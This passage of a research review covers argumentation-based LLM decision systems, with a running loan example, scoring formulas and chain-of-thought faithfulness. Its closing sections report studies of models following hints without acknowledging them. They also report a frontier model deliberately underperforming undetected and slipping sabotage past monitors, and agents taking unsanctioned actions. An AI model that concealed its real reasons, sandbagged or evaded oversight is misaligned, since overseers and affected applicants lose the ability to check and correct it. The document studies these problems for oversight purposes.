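*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats retrieved passages as the arguments. The system retrieves five or ten passages about a claim, and a language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The system discards the irrelevant ones, and the model then marks which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. The claim and every passage start with a strength of 0.5, and a formula calculates their final strengths.

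In one example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two of the five passages are excluded because they are about dementia risk and antioxidants. Of the remaining three, two support the claim and one contradicts it, and the claim's final score is 0.67.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on public-health claims, using Wikipedia as the source, and on claims by US presidential candidates, using Reddit discussions. On the health claims, GPT-4.1 mini was right 83.8% of the time with no documents. Giving it ten passages in the ordinary way reduced that to 67.0%, and adding chain of thought reduced it further to 64.7%. With ArgRAG and the same number of passages, it reached 89.8%. On the political claims, it scored 72.5% with no documents, 71.9% with chain of thought and 80.4% with ArgRAG. ArgRAG also scored higher than the other methods with the two older models in the study,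 although on the health claims it beat using no documents by only one or two points.

These are the best results for argumentation in this section. The graph seems to explain part of the improvement, because ordinary retrieval still did worse than using no documents even when the model was told to ignore irrelevant passages. Accuracy also rose when the graph included relations between passages as well as their relations to the claim. However, ArgRAG queries the model directly whenever it finds no relevant passage, so some of its correct answers may involve no arguments.

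Starting every passage at 0.5 is crude, since it gives a careless Reddit comment the same weight as a careful one. In a loan file, a bank statement and an unsigned note would start out equal. Zhu and colleagues tried using the search engine's relevance scores instead, but that worked less well. They also point out that one passage may contain several arguments, even contradictory ones. An applicant's letter that admits the missed payments and explains the illness would be both an attack on approving the loan and a reply to that attack, but ArgRAG would have to give it one label.

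A model can also read the retrieved passages and write its own arguments from them. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) did this with summaries of news articles to predict future events. On 388 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the articles raised the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 2, from 68% to 81%. On 2,923 questions from another site, New York Times articles reduced Llama 3's accuracy from 75% to 44% in one setting. Relevant news can evidently produce bad arguments, so a system needs testing both with and without its documents.

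### Asking several models

A single model may miss an argument that another would produce. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects arguments from three small models. Each can give up to three arguments for or against the claim, in any mix, and up to three more about each of those. The system can merge arguments with similar meanings. GPT-4o mini, which writes none of the arguments, then rates them for relevance, factual accuracy and clarity.

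Using an outside model as the rater makes sense because a model that has learned something false will probably give a high score to an argument based on it. Ng and colleagues report that MArgE can significantly outperform the small models, GPT-4o mini alone, earlier ArgLLMs and free-form debate between models. The comparison with GPT-4o mini matters most because otherwise the improvement might have come only from using a stronger model as the rater.

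The arguments can also come from one model playing several roles. *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) has a generator propose a treatment and a verifier ask critical questions about it, such as whether it has side effects. If the proposal fails a question, the generator writes an argument against it. A program then works out which proposals survive. On 300 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-4 scored 67.8% when it answered directly, 71.4% with chain of thought and 83.3% with this method. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the method allowed up to eight turns of dialogue per question.

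One of their examples shows why it helps for an argument graph to include support as well as attacks. A young woman with a tremor needs a drug to prevent her headaches, and the system considers valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. Two arguments about side effects defeat valproic acid, and the other two drugs remain tied. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for tremor, which would break the tie, but the formal graph contains only attacks, so that fact cannot count in propranolol's favour.

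Gorur and colleagues combined whole graphs from different models, with mixed results. In one setting, Mixtral alone predicted 56% of events correctly and Llama 3 alone 63%, but their combined graph predicted only 43%. Other pairs did better than either of their members. The largest gains came from combining graphs based on different news sources. Similarly, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given identical evidence tend to converge on similar forecasts and do little better than one model. A bank seeking a second opinion on a loan might therefore benefit more from giving one model the credit file and another the bank statements than from giving both models everything.

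### Four ways the arguments go wrong

Language models can produce invented facts as fluently as real ones. A model might write that the applicant once defaulted on a car loan, and nothing in the graph would distinguish this from her real missed payments. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that each argument should cite the passage it came from. The officer could then check the file and find no car loan. An ArgLLM that relies only on its training has no passage to cite. ArgRAG uses the passages themselves as arguments, so it cannot invent one, although a passage may be false or the model may misjudge which side it supports. A low rating can also limit an invented argument's influence. In an example from Ng and colleagues, the outside rater gave two invented arguments scores of 0.05.

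Missing options are harder to notice, because a graph about approving or refusing a loan looks complete even if a smaller loan would have suited everyone. ArgEval's list of nine treatments left out all combinations, although doctors commonly give glioblastoma patients radiotherapy and chemotherapy together. This was a deliberate simplification for an experiment, but it would be a serious gap in a hospital. The best check is to have a specialist list the options before seeing the system's list. Another warning sign is that every option comes out weak. Hong and colleagues conjecture that when none of the proposed treatments survives, the model has made a reasoning error or lacks the necessary knowledge, but the list could also have left out the right treatment.

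A language model asked to argue each side tends to produce an argument even when no good one exists. ArgLLMs let the model answer "N/A", but under the prompt's instructions an argument is worth giving if "there is a non-zero probability that the claim is true", a standard almost any claim meets. In one ArgLLM example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the attacking argument opens by citing a lack of precise historical records, yet the model rated it at 70%. In another, a fallacious attacking argument got 0.9 and led the system to the wrong answer. Accuracy also often fell at depth 2, and Gorur and colleagues suspect this was because the second layer contained irrelevant arguments.

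An experimenter can measure this by giving the system plainly true claims and counting how often it declines to attack them. If it nearly always produces an attack, its attacks on doubtful claims deserve less trust too. MArgE lets the model choose how many arguments to write, so it doesn't have to produce arguments for both sides. But the model can then leave out the case against the answer it favours, which is the case an officer most needs to see.

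The last failure is restating one argument as several. Suppose a model gives three reasons to refuse the loan: the applicant missed two payments, her credit file shows arrears, and she has been unreliable with debt. All three describe the same two payments, but the formula would treat them as three attackers. Something similar seems to have happened in ArgEval, which ranked a long course of radiotherapy too highly for one elderly patient because four supporting arguments outweighed two correct attacks. In Dejl and colleagues' description, the supporting arguments were that the long course suits patients in good general condition, so ArgEval seems to have counted one reason four times.

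Gorur and colleagues address this by merging arguments that are similar in wording and meaning, if they are on the same side of the same point. If two models write the same attack and score it 0.2 and 0.7, the combined graph has one attack with the average score, 0.45. Averaging mostly worked better than taking the higher score. But similar arguments don't always make the same point. "She missed two payments" and "she missed two payments while earning a good salary" are nearly the same sentence, but the second adds a reason to think that she can't manage money. A more reliable test is to ask what would refute each argument. If a single bank statement would refute all three reasons for refusing the loan, the graph should count them as one.

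These failures also compound. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study in which language models did well at individual argument-writing tasks but worse when the researchers chained the tasks together. ArgEval's chain includes listing the options, writing the arguments, scoring them, formalising their conditions and extracting the patient's details, and an error at any step can change the recommendation. A developer should check each step separately, because a wrong final score does not show which step failed.

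## Weighing the arguments to reach a recommendation

After a language model writes its arguments, a program turns them into a recommendation using a base score for each argument and a formula for combining the scores. The choice of either can determine the recommendation. In the loan example, stating the applicant's income twice turns a refusal into an approval.

### Where base scores come from

A base score can represent the certainty of an argument's premises or the credibility of its source (Amgoud and David, 2021, *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*). Others use it for relevance. So the 0.8 on the missed payments could mean that the bank is fairly sure of its records, or that it is certain of them and regards missed payments as a serious warning. An applicant who wants to dispute the 0.8 needs to know which of these the bank means.

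Some argument graphs separate these by putting a second number, also from 0 to 1, on each attack or support. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), the program multiplies an argument's strength by the weight of its link before combining it with anything else. The bank could then give the missed payments a score of 1.0, because it has the records, and the link to the loan a weight of 0.8. It would lower the score if a bank statement contradicted the records, and the weight if evidence showed that missed payments predict little.

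A bank could ask its credit experts to score the arguments. Freedman and colleagues expect people's scores for a single argument to vary a lot, so the bank would need several experts and a way to settle their disagreements.

Base scores and link weights can also come from data. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film recommender, where the base scores can come from reviews and the link weights from the user's preferences. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) suggests scoring an expert's arguments by that expert's track record. If the expert was right *t* times and wrong *f* times, the score is *t*/(*t* + *f*). To stop one lucky judgment from earning a perfect score, the builder can add imaginary cases to both counts. An expert who was right five times and wrong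 twice scores 6/9, or 0.67, with one imaginary case added to each count, and 15/27, or 0.56, with ten added to each.

A bank could score a credit bureau this way, using past disputes over its entries. But the score would measure only how often the entries are right, and the bank would still have to decide how much a correct entry matters.

### Asking the model for a number

The ArgLLMs in the previous section get their base scores by asking the language model to rate each argument. Since models are often overconfident about their own writing, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested whether more elaborate methods would do better. They tried three alternatives, which all generate ten samples and treat disagreement between them as doubt:

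- *Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.
- *Eccentricity* uses a second model to judge which samples imply each other, then measures how far they lie from their common centre.
- *LUQ* also uses a second model, and compares how strongly the samples imply each other with how strongly they contradict each other.

The researchers reused the three sets of 500 claims from the ArgLLM experiments and tested each set with three models and four ArgLLM settings, for a total of 36 configurations. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a claim's final strength and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

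| Method | Configurations tried | Most accurate | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 36 | 25 | 18 |
| LUQ | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Semantic entropy | 24 | 1 | 7 |
| Eccentricity | 36 | 1 | 2 |

The accuracy column adds up to 37 because of one tie. In the 11 configurations where asking directly did not come first, it was not significantly worse than the method that did. Its largest lead over the next best method was 14.6 percentage points, and its largest deficit was 2.8 points. It also takes much less computation because it needs neither the ten samples nor the second model.

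The alternatives were at a disadvantage, though. They produce raw numbers on their own scales, so Zhou and colleagues sorted each method's outputs into 20 equal-sized groups and spaced the groups evenly from 0 to 1. This gives many arguments a low score even if nearly all of them are good, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably hurt the results. They also used fairly small models and ran each configuration only once.

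Still, sampling seems a poor fit for arguments. A model could give ten different good reasons for approving a loan, and these methods would treat the variety as doubt. They would also treat the model as certain if it repeated one false reason ten times. Asking the model directly for a score is a sensible default. But the experiment doesn't show that an argument rated 0.8 deserves 0.8, because with one argument on each side and a neutral starting score, an ArgLLM only has to score the better argument higher.

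### The DF-QuAD formula

ArgLLMs combine the scores with DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. The program starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strengths equal their base scores, and works towards the option. At each argument, it first combines the strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ of the attackers into one number:

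*F*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

It does the same for the supporters. A side with no arguments gets 0. Let *a* be the combined attack, *s* the combined support and *b* the base score of the argument in question. Its strength is then:

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if support is greater
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if attack is greater
- *b* if they are equal

The stronger side moves the argument's score part of the way from its base score towards 1 or 0, and the distance depends on how much stronger that side is.

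In the loan case, approving starts at 0.5. The income supports it at 0.6, and the missed payments attack it at 0.8. The applicant has not yet mentioned her illness. With one argument on each side, *s* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.8, so the strength of approving is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. That is below the 0.5 threshold, so the system recommends refusing.

DF-QuAD has a known weakness when arguments have the maximum strength of 1. One attacker with a strength of 1 brings the combined attack to 1, so further attackers make no difference. A single supporter with a strength of 1 then cancels all the attackers. A bank that enters its records as certain facts could soon encounter this problem.

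### Saying the same thing twice

Suppose the model writes that the applicant's income covers the repayments and then adds that she earns enough to afford the loan. It gives both arguments 0.6. The combined support is now 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, more than the attack of 0.8. The strength of approving becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52, and the system recommends approving even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

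Even weak arguments can outweigh a stronger one if they are repeated. Sixteen copies of a supporting argument scored at 0.1 have a combined strength of 0.81, enough to outweigh the missed payments. The original ArgLLMs limited this risk by writing one argument on each side of a point. The system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) also uses DF-QuAD but allows any number on each side, so repetition is a bigger risk there.

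The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before calculating anything. *ARGORA* (2026) does this in two stages. It drops a new argument that is too similar to anything one level up in the graph, then avoids keeping several similar arguments under the same parent. In the loan case, dropping the second statement about income would bring the score for approving back to 0.40. But a similarity cut-off has to treat partly overlapping arguments as either the same or separate.

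Amgoud and David instead discount an argument by how much it overlaps with the others. In their example, three arguments of strength 1 attack a proposal. Two are the same point in different words (better living standards and better quality of life), and the third overlaps with them to a degree *α*. One reasonable adjustment keeps the first at 1 and reduces its duplicate to 0 and the third to 1 − *α*. Their formula then gives the proposal a strength of 1/(3 − *α*), which is 0.4 if *α* is 0.5. Without the adjustment, its strength would be 0.25.

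Their method covers only attacks, but the same discount could apply to supporters. If the system rated the two income arguments as half similar, the second would count as 0.3, the combined support would be 0.72, and approving would end at 0.46. Any similarity above about 17% would keep the recommendation at refusal. The discount needs to be chosen carefully, though. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues had already proposed two discount formulas in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, and Amgoud and David show that both break some of the conditions a sensible discount should meet.

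A cruder option is to count mainly the strongest argument on each side. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a "max-based" semantics, which favours the quality of attackers over their number, and a "card-based" one, which favours number over quality. If only the strongest supporter counted, repeating the income would not help an applicant. But an applicant with a good income, savings and a guarantor would get credit for only one of them. *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, by Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, studies semantics between these two, where a set number of weak attacks can make up for a strong one.

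None of these formulas can detect a duplicate from the scores alone. Two supporting arguments scored at 0.6 could both describe the same income, or one could describe income and the other separate savings, in which case 0.52 would be a fair result. To tell which is true, a person has to read the arguments or a model has to compare them.

### The quadratic energy formula

Potyka proposed another formula in 2018, the quadratic energy model. In Potyka's picture of it, supporters push an argument's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and gravity pulls it back to its base score. The final strength is the point where these forces balance. The *energy* at an argument is the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

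*E* = sum of supporters − sum of attackers

A second function turns the energy into an effect between 0 and 1:

*h*(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)² / (1 + max(*x*, 0)²)

With a base score of *b*, the final strength is:

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*(*E*) − *b* × *h*(−*E*)

For the loan, *E* = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and *h*(0.2) = 0.04/1.04, or about 0.038. The strength of approving is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.038, or about 0.48. The system still recommends refusing, but by a much smaller margin than under DF-QuAD, because squaring shrinks small differences. Repetition does more harm here, since stating the income twice raises the energy to 0.4 and the strength of approving to about 0.57.

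The quadratic energy formula avoids the saturation problem, since every extra attacker lowers the energy. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, object to another feature. If an argument starts at 1 and has two attackers of strength 1, its final strength is 0.2. If it has seven such attackers and five such supporters, the energy is still −2 and the result is still 0.2, although the two sides are now nearly even. One of their replacements scales the energy down when total attack and total support are both large, and it gives 0.9 in the second case. It doesn't solve the duplication problem, because it gives 0.503 for the loan with the income stated twice, which is still an approval.

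The choice of formula matters less if a system only has to answer true or false. Freedman and colleagues ran their ArgLLM experiments with both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The average accuracies in their table are almost the same, although they describe quadratic energy as slightly worse. The largest difference in any one setting is five percentage points. With a neutral starting score and one argument on each side, the two formulas got identical results because both give the answer supported by the higher-scoring argument.

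The choice of formula matters more if someone uses the strength itself. In Alfano and colleagues' example about AI and jobs, a claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the restricted Euler-based semantics.

### Weight of evidence

Probability theory offers a different way to add up reasons. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called *weight of evidence* to show people the evidence for and against each option. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, it is a log-likelihood ratio:

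woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ]

The weight of a piece of evidence compares how common that evidence is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights to the log of the prior odds gives the log of the updated odds.

Let the hypothesis be that the applicant would repay. Suppose 5% of borrowers who repay have two missed payments on file, compared with 20% of those who default. The weight of the missed payments is log(0.05/0.20), or −1.39 in natural logarithms. Suppose also 90% of those who repay have an income like hers, compared with 60% of those who default. The weight of her income is log(0.9/0.6), or +0.41. If nine out of ten borrowers repay, the odds of repayment start at 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the two ratios, 0.25 and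 1.5, gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%.

The bank can check these numbers against its records. The calculation also includes how often borrowers repay in general, which the argument graph for the loan leaves out.

Adding the weights, however, assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Counting the income twice would raise the probability to 84%, so a bank that required 80% would change its decision, just as it did under DF-QuAD. With probability theory, we can at least work out how much weight a repeat should have. If the second statement only restates the first, its weight should be zero, because once we have the first, the second is no more likely to come from people who repay than from people who default. But a program that calculates each weight separately cannot detect the repeat.

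Le and colleagues classified house prices as low, medium or high using six features, including construction quality and kitchen quality. These two are probably correlated, so a model that assumes independence may count some of the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues note that other probabilistic models would work too. They also let an expert multiply each weight by an importance score. For example, a doctor looking at a skin image could set the score for dense hair to zero, whatever weight the model gives it.

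Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, prefer argument graphs to weight of evidence. Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, is an author of both papers. One of their reasons is that evidence in a graph can bear on other evidence, as the illness does on the missed payments, which a sum of separate weights cannot represent. A fuller probability model could include this by estimating how often people repay after missing payments through illness, but the bank would need enough such borrowers in its records. The bank can add the illness to an argument graph without those records, although the score would then be a guess.

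### Principles for ranking options

With so many formulas available, researchers compare them by the principles they satisfy. Yin and colleagues treat evaluative AI as a problem of ranking options by the evidence for and against them, and propose these principles, among others:

- **Monotonicity:** adding or strengthening evidence for an option should never lower its rank.
- **Balance:** changes that leave the total evidence for and against an option equal should not affect the ranking.
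- **Equivalence:** two options with the same evidence, equally weighted, should rank equally.
- **Dominance:** if two options have equivalent evidence against them and one has more or stronger evidence for it, that option should rank at least as high.
- **Robustness:** small changes in the evidence should not cause large or counterintuitive reversals.

The paper reports that four semantics, including a version of quadratic energy with weighted links, satisfy monotonicity, balance, equivalence and dominance. DF-QuAD is not one of the four. The paper leaves open whether any existing method is robust.

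Whether DF-QuAD is monotonic depends on the definition. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* proves that it is monotonic in the sense that strengthening a supporter never weakens what it supports. Alfano and colleagues mark it as failing monotonicity, which makes sense only under a stricter definition, where strengthening a supporter must strengthen what it supports. DF-QuAD fails this because once one supporter has a strength of 1, strengthening the others has no effect.

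Even where the principle holds for strengths, it can fail for rankings. Suppose the bank is choosing between the full loan, with a base score of 0.6, and a smaller loan, with a base score of 0.5. The applicant's income supports both. The smaller loan also has the support of a second argument, scored at 0.3, that it would leave her with some savings. Under quadratic energy, if the income has a score of 0.2, the full loan ranks first by 0.615 to 0.600. If the bank raises that score to 0.6, both loans get stronger, but the smaller one ranks first by 0.724 to 0.706. Stronger evidence for the full loan has lowered its rank. This may be sensible, but it means the principle needs an exception for evidence that options share.

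None of the five principles rules out the duplication problem either. The second income argument turned a refusal into an approval by adding support to the graph, which monotonicity allows. Amgoud and David propose a separate principle for this, *sensitivity to similarity*, under which an argument should be stronger when the attacks on it overlap more.

Robustness is difficult because any formula that bases its recommendation on scores will switch recommendations at some point, and near that point a small error can change the result. In the loan case, lowering the missed payments score from 0.8 to 0.7 and raising the income score from 0.6 to 0.7 produces an exact tie under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Errors of that size seem likely when the scores come from a language model, which may give a different rating on a second run. A bank could at least shift every score by 0.1 in each direction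 and tell the officer whether the recommendation stays the same.

### What a strength of 0.68 means

If the system reports a strength of 0.68 for approving a loan, this does not imply a 68% chance that the applicant will repay or that approving is the right decision.

Readers need both the formula and the base score to interpret a final score of 0.68 for approving. If the base score was 0.5, a final score of 0.68 means that combined support exceeds combined attack by 0.36 under DF-QuAD, or that the supporters' total exceeds the attackers' total by 0.75 under quadratic energy. If the base score was 0.6, a lead of only 0.2 would produce the same final score under DF-QuAD.

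Strengths also behave differently from probabilities. If the bank lends the money and the applicant repays without trouble, it becomes more likely that her missed payments were exceptional, and a probability model would reflect this. In an argument graph, influence runs only along the arrows, from the illness to the missed payments to the loan, and never back. Potyka describes this property, called *directionality*, as a difference between weighted argumentation and probabilistic approaches.

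A strength could still work as a probability in practice. The Brier scores from Zhou and colleagues test this, because computing them means treating the final strength as the probability that the claim is true. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. When the researchers asked the model directly for its base scores, the final strengths did worse than that in 11 of the 36 configurations, all involving Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. GPT-4o mini scored between 0.135 and 0.225, so its strengths carried some information about how likely the claims were to be true.

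A bank could work out its own conversion by finding past borrowers with strengths near 0.68 and counting how many repaid. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the formula, and it would have no repayment data for the people it refused.

The bank could also avoid relying too heavily on the exact number by making no recommendation when the strength is close to the threshold. The system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* sorts claims into true, false and uncertain. If the bank treated strengths from 0.45 to 0.55 as uncertain, the original loan application, which has a strength of 0.48 under quadratic energy, would go to the officer without a recommendation. Under DF-QuAD its strength is 0.40, and the system would still recommend refusing it, so the bank would have to choose the range to suit the formula.

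## Checking that the stated reasons produced the recommendation

The bank's system can now give reasons for a recommendation and calculate how strongly they support it. But disproving a reason helps the applicant only if that reason contributed to the recommendation.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasons produced the output. A reason can be plausible (sound convincing) or true (fit the facts) without being faithful. Suppose the system refuses the loan because of a missed payment and gives that as its reason, but the payment was another customer's. The reason is faithful but false, and the applicant can get the refusal reversed by showing that the payment wasn't hers. Now suppose both missed payments are hers, and the system cites them but refuses her because of her postcode. That reason is plausible and true but unfaithful, so the system would still refuse her even if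 she fully explained the payments.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. They set four criteria:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a stated reason changes the output.
- **Causal dependence:** the output comes from the stated reasons, not from something they cover up.
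- **Completeness:** the reasons leave out nothing important.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement.

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from studies of models' step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*.

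### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In a 2023 experiment summarised by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the pattern, and wrote detailed arguments for whichever answer they had picked.

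Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues instead tested models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added one of six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as a remark about which answer an expert prefers. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

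Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint made a lot:

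| What the hint told the model | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least are also the most likely to appear in a loan file, which might contain an earlier refusal or a branch manager's opinion.

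The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap with Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment. The standard alone can change a result substantially. For the professor hint, the figure was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% under a second method that began with a keyword search. A model that wrote "the professor says C, but I will check" and then settled on C would pass a keyword search. It seems safe to conclude that models often leave out what influenced their answers, but not to quote any one figure as a model's faithfulness.

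Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to users. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a bank stored the reasoning but showed its loan officers only the final answer, they would not see most of the acknowledgments they need.

### Why the text and the computation differ

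Barez and colleagues argue that these omissions arise partly because a language model processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. The text can therefore follow at most one of several routes to the answer. In one of their examples, researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

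Models also correct mistakes without mentioning them. A model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

Faithfulness matters because people rely on the text of a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

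One good reply, from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that an explanation compresses the reasoning, so a model that leaves out a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful explanation can omit a lot, provided it includes what is causally important. But the hints in these tests changed the answer, so they were causally important. An account that leaves out the deciding factor is little more useful to a refused applicant than a false one.

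The other reply is that imperfect explanations are still informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how well one model can predict another's behaviour with and without seeing the second model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but corrected only 11% to 36.5% of the wrong predictions. The results were similar with chains of thought in place of explanations written for users.

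### Reading the reasoning anyway

A chain of thought can be useful without being a full explanation, because someone looking for misconduct needs only some sign of it in the text. A chain of thought that shows such signs has a property called *monitorability*. After an incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites this as an example of what developers stand to lose without monitorability.

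The case for monitoring is strongest when a model cannot do the task without writing out the steps, because the text is then part of the computation and the model has to put some of any complicated plan into words. Reconciling three years of bank statements might require this, but a capable model could probably weigh one income against two missed payments without writing anything. Even when a model needs to write, it may not need the words to mean anything. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as rows of dots.

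The latest models rely less on their written reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, which distinguishes ordinary tests from tests that give the model an incentive to evade monitors. When given that incentive, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that, according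 to the system card, monitorability was lower at most output lengths.

Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete many more tasks with no chain of thought, which weakens the argument that models must write down their plans. Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its internal scores for unfaithful thinking are improving. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

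Evidence of monitorability can't replace such tests. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show this with two case studies in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one, they added authority hints to factual questions. A monitor distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

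In the other study, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found internal activity linked to one of its stated reasoning steps, and interfering with that activity sometimes changed the verdict, which is some evidence that the step mattered. A jury of three OpenAI models could not reliably grade the analyses, even when given the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across the three models whose analyses it graded, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A loan officer could likewise miss a mistake in the reasoning even with a perfectly faithful explanation of it.

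### "Faithful by construction"

Supporters of argument graphs believe the graphs can avoid the problem. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl and colleagues call explanations drawn from such graphs "faithful by construction". Freedman and colleagues make a similar claim for ArgLLMs, which prompt a model for arguments and scores and then apply a formula. They compare the graph to a decision tree, whose rules explain its output faithfully because they compute it.

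The claim is correct for the last step. The formula uses only the arguments and their scores, so a hint in the loan file can influence the result only by changing the graph. With chain of thought, a hint could influence the answer without changing the stated reasoning.

But a language model supplied everything the formula uses. Suppose it scores two missed payments at 0.8 for applicants from a poor district and at 0.5 for everyone else. With the income still at 0.6 and a neutral start, DF-QuAD gives 0.40 and a refusal for an applicant from the poor district, and 0.55 and an approval for anyone else. Both graphs correctly record the calculation, but the district appears in neither. The comparison with a decision tree fails here because a tree can take an applicant's income straight from the file, whereas the scores in the graph are a model's estimates.

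The same limit applies outside argumentation. *MARS* (2026) presents a system in which a language model generates claims about suspected malware and a fixed policy computes a score from their category and severity. Anyone with the saved claims can repeat the calculation. *MARS* notes that this does not show that the claims are right or reveal the model's internal reasoning, and that another call to the model may produce different claims.

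By the criteria of Barez and colleagues, the recommendation depends on the graph, but the graph does not fully explain the recommendation because it leaves out why the model chose these arguments and gave them these scores.

### The score that no argument explains

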